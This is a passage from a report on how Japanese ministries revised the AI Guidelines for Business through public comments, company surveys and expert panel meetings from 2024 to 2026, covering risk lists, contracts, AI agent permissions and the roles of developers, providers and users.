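The consumer advisers' association was one of the draft's strongest supporters. It found the examples of risks useful for ordinary consumers, including minors. It argued that restricting the use of AI would not remove every risk and could create new ones if people turned to unexpected uses, so consumers also needed to know the dangers. The association and the commercial broadcasters are also listed beside a request for active support for education, on the grounds that neither schools nor workplaces were able to teach people about AI. The ministries recorded these comments as agreement and said they would refer to them in future.

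Individuals were less satisfied, and one called it abnormal that the draft excluded people outside business even if they suffer losses from AI. The ministries kept the exclusion but added a sentence saying that the guidelines cover how businesses should treat these people.

The ministries also accepted two requests for more honest information. An individual pointed out that the draft told businesses to explain the advantages of an AI service but not its drawbacks, and the ministries added the risks. Another was concerned about companies that falsely claim to use AI, so the ministries asked businesses to state how far they use it, as well as the fact that they do.

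NAFCA's main request was for a strongly worded duty on businesses to try to maintain employment, in the arts and elsewhere. The ministries replied that the section on education and retraining already reflected the point. However, that section is about preparing people for new ways of working rather than keeping the jobs they already have.

### Calls for binding law and penalties

The clearest demands for binding law appear in a row on copyright, where commenters asked for legislation in place of guidelines and for penalties for infringement. The row lists the creators' group, the Commercial Broadcasters Association, the Japan Intellectual Property Association, the Prototype Policy Institute and Resonate. The ministries "took note" of the comments and mentioned the footnote on the Agency for Cultural Affairs' work, but gave no reason for declining to legislate or introduce penalties.

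Some of those named in that row may not have wanted a new law. The Japan Intellectual Property Association is also listed among the supporters of soft law, and may have wanted only an explanation of how existing law applies, which is another item in the copyright row. The consumer advisers and the film copyright association also appear among the supporters of soft law, so the disagreement was not simply between industry and everyone else.

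Individuals made some of the most far-reaching proposals. One said that guidelines could no longer control impersonation and wanted penalties for malicious use. Others, listed together with the creators' group, proposed banning generative AI or allowing only licensed people to use it. Another suggestion was to start with stricter rules than necessary and relax them after seeing what other countries did. The ministries gave all of these proposals the stock reply.

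More than 70% of anime industry professionals in a NAFCA survey also favoured legal regulation of generative AI, according to Automaton's *Majority of anime industry professionals want the use of AI to be legally regulated* (2023).

People were still asking for rules with penalties and compulsory watermarks or labels in November 2025, when the Cabinet Office consulted the public on the outline of its guideline under the AI Promotion Act. *「指針骨子」に対する意見募集の結果概要* (2025) lists both among the main requests in 352 comments, 298 of them from individuals.

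## Whose views shaped version 1.1, and which requests did it meet?

The expert panels had the most influence on version 1.1. MIC and METI credited panel members with contributing to all seven topics of the revision, and businesses with contributing to only one, the practical advice and case studies on managing AI. Some panel members work for companies, so industry had more say than this suggests. Even so, the ministries deferred many of the complaints from their business survey to later editions.

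### What businesses said in the survey

MIC presented the results of the survey and interviews on 18 February 2025, 17 days before its panels received complete drafts of version 1.1. Of the 80 companies, 79% knew the guidelines and 40% had used them at work. Another 11% had used only the older texts that the guidelines replaced, 33% had used none of these but planned to, and 16% had used none and did not plan to. Only 9% had used the annex's checklist or worksheets, and 46% did not know they existed. MIC did not explain how it chose the companies, so the figures may not represent Japanese businesses as a whole.

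Several companies found the wording too abstract. One used the guidelines to check that it had not overlooked anything, but turned to papers by AI companies for actual tests. Another had made a risk assessment sheet but struggled to find objective criteria for approving or rejecting a use of AI.

Respondents also had trouble with the three roles. One respondent was unsure whether a company that uses an AI service in its own work and passes the output to customers is only a business user or also a provider. Another pointed out that some firms that build IT systems for clients count as providers by definition, though in practice they are almost entirely users.

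Others complained about length and format. One respondent had given up reading the guidelines, and a business user wanted a separate document for each role. Companies asked for summaries, videos and links within the PDF. One said the checklist read like an audit and suggested a multiple-choice quiz that would score companies.

Respondents doubted that small firms and start-ups could tell from the guidelines what to do, and asked for examples of a minimum standard. A company with offices abroad wanted a list of differences between the guidelines and global standards, because it needed to convince colleagues and regulators there that the guidelines were adequate. Another wanted the government to combine the guidance from different ministries, including the advice on copyright.

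One AI vendor worried because some customers insisted that it comply with the guidelines. This supports industry groups' 2024 warning that Japanese companies treat voluntary guidelines as binding.

MIC accepted most of the criticism. It acknowledged that the guidelines lacked concrete criteria, model practices for small firms and a comparison with foreign rules.

### What the ministries changed

MIC's panels had asked for an update on the risks of AI. The ministries divided the risks into technical risks, sorted by the stage at which they arise, and social risks, which concern ethics and law, the economy, information and the environment. They added over-reliance on AI, job losses, and the concentration of data and profits. They also matched the risks with the relevant principles and examples of countermeasures.

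The new advice on contracts came from METI's panel. The ministries distinguished between contracts for using a general AI service, customising one and developing a new system. They acknowledged that some companies give up on AI or hesitate to adopt it because there is no clear standard for who is liable after an accident. They advised the parties to share the risk, consider insurance and review the contract when circumstances change. This may help companies negotiate, but it does not settle who is liable when a contract does not address liability.

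Both panels wanted more on generative AI. The ministries added passages on multimodal AI, which handles several kinds of data such as text and images, and on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents before answering. In the main text, the ministries note that RAG may reduce false output but can make answers more alike, so it may not suit work that needs originality. They also warn that multimodal AI can produce output realistic enough to mislead people, and suggest involving human judgement.

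The ministries gave much less space to AI agents, systems that act on their own to reach a goal. MIC acknowledged in December 2025 that version 1.1 did not define agents, mentioned only productivity as a benefit, and dealt with their risks in a footnote.

Businesses had more influence on the practical advice. Because companies had reported difficulty with the risk-based approach, the ministries added an example in which a business identifies possible risks and a minimum safeguard for each of six points, including transparency, fairness and intellectual property. Companies had also reported staff shortages, so the ministries advised them to define the skills they need and use material from industry associations for training.

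There were three new case studies:

- NTT DATA, an IT company, has a dedicated AI governance office and contact points across its group.
- Ubie, a start-up with few staff to spare, relies on cooperation between the team that promotes AI and the team that assesses its risks. It follows new developments through industry associations.
- Kobe City has an ordinance on AI and assesses risk on ten points, taking account of effects on residents.

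The new examples brought the total to nine, according to the ministries' overview of the annex. Most of the others concern large companies such as NEC, Toshiba and Panasonic, so a member of METI's panel asked for more examples from smaller companies that use AI but do not develop it.

The ministries also revised two definitions. They explained that "bias" can mean a statistical skew or a psychological tendency, and they cited the NIST categories in the main text, having added them to the annex after the 2024 round. For "transparency", they added the definition from the EU's AI Act and noted that countries differ on who must disclose information, to whom and why.

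### What the panels discussed in March 2025

At the 7 March meeting of MIC's panels, Narihara, a member, objected to one example of social risk, discrimination in triage (deciding which patients to treat first). Narihara thought this too specific and wanted wording that covered any use of AI to select people, for instance in medicine or education. Another member, Nakagawa, also found it odd to single out triage and suggested adding discrimination through scoring. According to MIC's minutes, an official, Ogura, replied that the ministries would keep reviewing the list and how detailed it should be. Ten days later, a member of METI's panel questioned how relevant triage was to Japanese companies.

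MIC and METI nevertheless kept the example in version 1.1. They replaced it only in version 1.2, with the broader "discriminatory output", which they also moved from the technical risks to the ethical and legal ones because technology alone does not determine what counts as discrimination. Narihara had made the same point, though he had been content for discrimination to appear in both categories.

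The ministries acted more quickly on a smaller request. A member of METI's panel pointed out that Britain's AI Safety Institute had been renamed the AI Security Institute, and the final text included the new name.

Narihara also asked the ministries to separate risks that a company can deal with from society-wide problems such as unemployment and damage to democracy. A list that mixes the two gives a company little idea of where its responsibility ends. Ogura said the ministries would have to try separating them before they knew whether it would work, and promised further discussion. The ministries did not list such a division among the changes for version 1.2, but they added that businesses should consider whether a countermeasure is feasible.

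Another member, Hayashi, asked whether the guidelines implied that a company that searched for risks properly but still missed one would be exempt from liability, so that fear of blame would not discourage the use of AI. Yamano, an MIC official, replied that the guidelines had always asked businesses to identify risks and keep improving how they manage them, within their resources. He added that developers of the most advanced models could show their efforts through the Hiroshima Process's public reporting scheme. He did not say whether such a company would be exempt, and voluntary guidelines could not have guaranteed an exemption. MIC said in December 2025 that it planned to draw on the work of a METI study group on civil liability.

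Hayashi also worried about "black box" systems, whose workings are hard to inspect. If neither the developer nor the operator can control such a system, it may be impossible to find out afterwards what went wrong. Hayashi wanted institutional arrangements to prevent this. Yamano pointed to a fuller description of the risk in the annex and to the main text's advice on keeping logs. He conceded that the government might need to look beyond soft law, and noted that the AI bill then before parliament provided for investigations after incidents.

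The bill came up repeatedly at METI's panel on 17 March. Article 13 required the government to prepare guidelines in line with international norms, and one member thought the article read as though it were the basis for the AI Guidelines for Business. The member argued that a legal basis would make companies take the guidelines more seriously. Others wanted the ministries to explain, once the bill had passed, how it related to the guidelines. METI's record of the comments does not name the speakers or include any answers from officials.

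The bill became the AI Promotion Act, which came fully into force on 1 September 2025, according to the law firm One Asia Lawyers (2026). That December, the government adopted a separate guideline under Article 13, on which the Cabinet Office had consulted the public. The AI Guidelines for Business therefore did not gain the legal basis the panel member had hoped for. At a panel meeting in November 2025, METI described them as a supplement that helps businesses put the Act's basic policy into practice.

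In March, a METI panel member said that users would see little difference between versions 1.0 and 1.1, because the changes to the main text were mostly notes. The same member asked whether future updates should make more use of a "multi-stakeholder process". The ministries already promise in the main text to involve a range of stakeholders in updates, so the question was partly about how they should keep that promise. Other members asked for regular surveys of how companies use the guidelines and what they want from them, and the ministries have continued the surveys.

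### What happened to the deferred requests

When the ministries presented version 1.1, they said they would consider the remaining points from the following year, but they did not list them. The table shows what they did about the main complaints from the survey.

| Complaint | Version 1.1 | Version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract wording | Example of the risk-based approach, three case studies | More guidance on weighing risks, two more case studies |
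| Unclear roles | Same three roles | Same three roles, with clearer tasks |
| Length and difficulty | Links from the table of contents | Separate introductory guide and a chatbot |
| Little for small firms | Case study of a start-up | Introductory guide for organisations new to AI governance |
| No comparison with foreign rules | EU definition of transparency | Updated references, but no announced list of differences |

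The ministries clarified the roles by assigning fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) to the developer and RAG setup to the provider. A company that fine-tunes a model and also offers it to customers has both roles.

The ministries also responded to a METI panel member who had complained in March 2025 that people confuse different meanings of "learning". Version 1.2 limits the word to the process that sets a model's internal values, so a model does not "learn" from instructions a user types in. They also added that false output can sometimes be useful, as Nakagawa had argued about image generation.

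Version 1.2 defines AI agents and "physical AI", such as robots that sense their surroundings and act on them. The ministries advised businesses to give agents only the permissions they need and to build in human judgement. They mostly put off addressing systems in which several agents work together.

They also put off deciding whether three roles are enough. In February 2026 Hayashi asked who should monitor agents that change their behaviour while in use. An official, Fujimoto, replied that the existing scheme could place too much responsibility on providers, and that the ministries might eventually add a role such as "AI operator". The panel's chair, Hirano, called a review unavoidable but pointed out that the AI Promotion Act assumes the same three roles. The exchange is in MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第29回）議事概要* (2026).

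### How the ministries prepared version 1.2

MIC labelled the replies to the October 2025 opinion inquiry as those of panel members, so the inquiry was not a public comment round. Over almost the same period, MIC surveyed companies belonging to five associations, including the Japan Deep Learning Association and the AI Governance Association. Of the respondents, 81% knew the guidelines and 46% had used them.

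These figures are slightly higher than those from February 2025, but they are weak evidence of progress because companies in such associations are probably more interested in AI governance than most. Fujimoto also acknowledged that the survey had not defined "use". Ochiai, a panel member, thought the survey might understate the guidelines' influence, since some companies follow industry standards that include parts of them.

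Respondents and panel members repeated many of the earlier complaints, especially that the guidelines were too long and their language too abstract. Some also saw too little benefit in following them, a point the Japan Association of New Economy had raised in 2024. MIC suggested an award for good practice as one possible response.

The ministries considered more than 150 opinions and other inputs for version 1.2. On 16 February 2026 MIC gave drafts of the main text, annex and introductory guide to panel members only. As with version 1.1, the ministries did not list public comments among their sources.

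### The update begun in October 2026

MIC's panel began work on the next edition on 30 October 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026), a news report based on the meeting papers. Officials proposed a table of precautions for AI agents, divided among developers, providers and business users. To keep an agent's permissions to a minimum, for example, the developer would restrict the data the model draws on, the provider would limit the agent's access to tools, and the business user would regularly check that the agent had not exceeded its permissions.

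Some other proposals respond to complaints from the surveys. Officials want to shorten the seven-page introduction and move the case studies into a separate volume, with more examples from small firms and from companies that use AI. But the table would give business users many new tasks, including checking logs and planning how to stop a malfunctioning agent. Small firms may find these difficult, and officials asked panel members whether any of the measures would be hard to carry out.

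The ministries have widened their survey to 14 organisations in MIC's field, 18 in METI's, and local governments. The panel has 32 members, including academics, lawyers, people from consumer groups, and employees of Google, Microsoft Japan, Fujitsu and SoftBank. All four companies also commented in the 2024 round.

MIC again let only panel members see some of the drafts, including the proposed changes to the list of risks. It plans to hold one or two more panel meetings and ask members for their opinions, before a final discussion in early March 2027 and publication later that month. The reported schedule does not include a public comment round.
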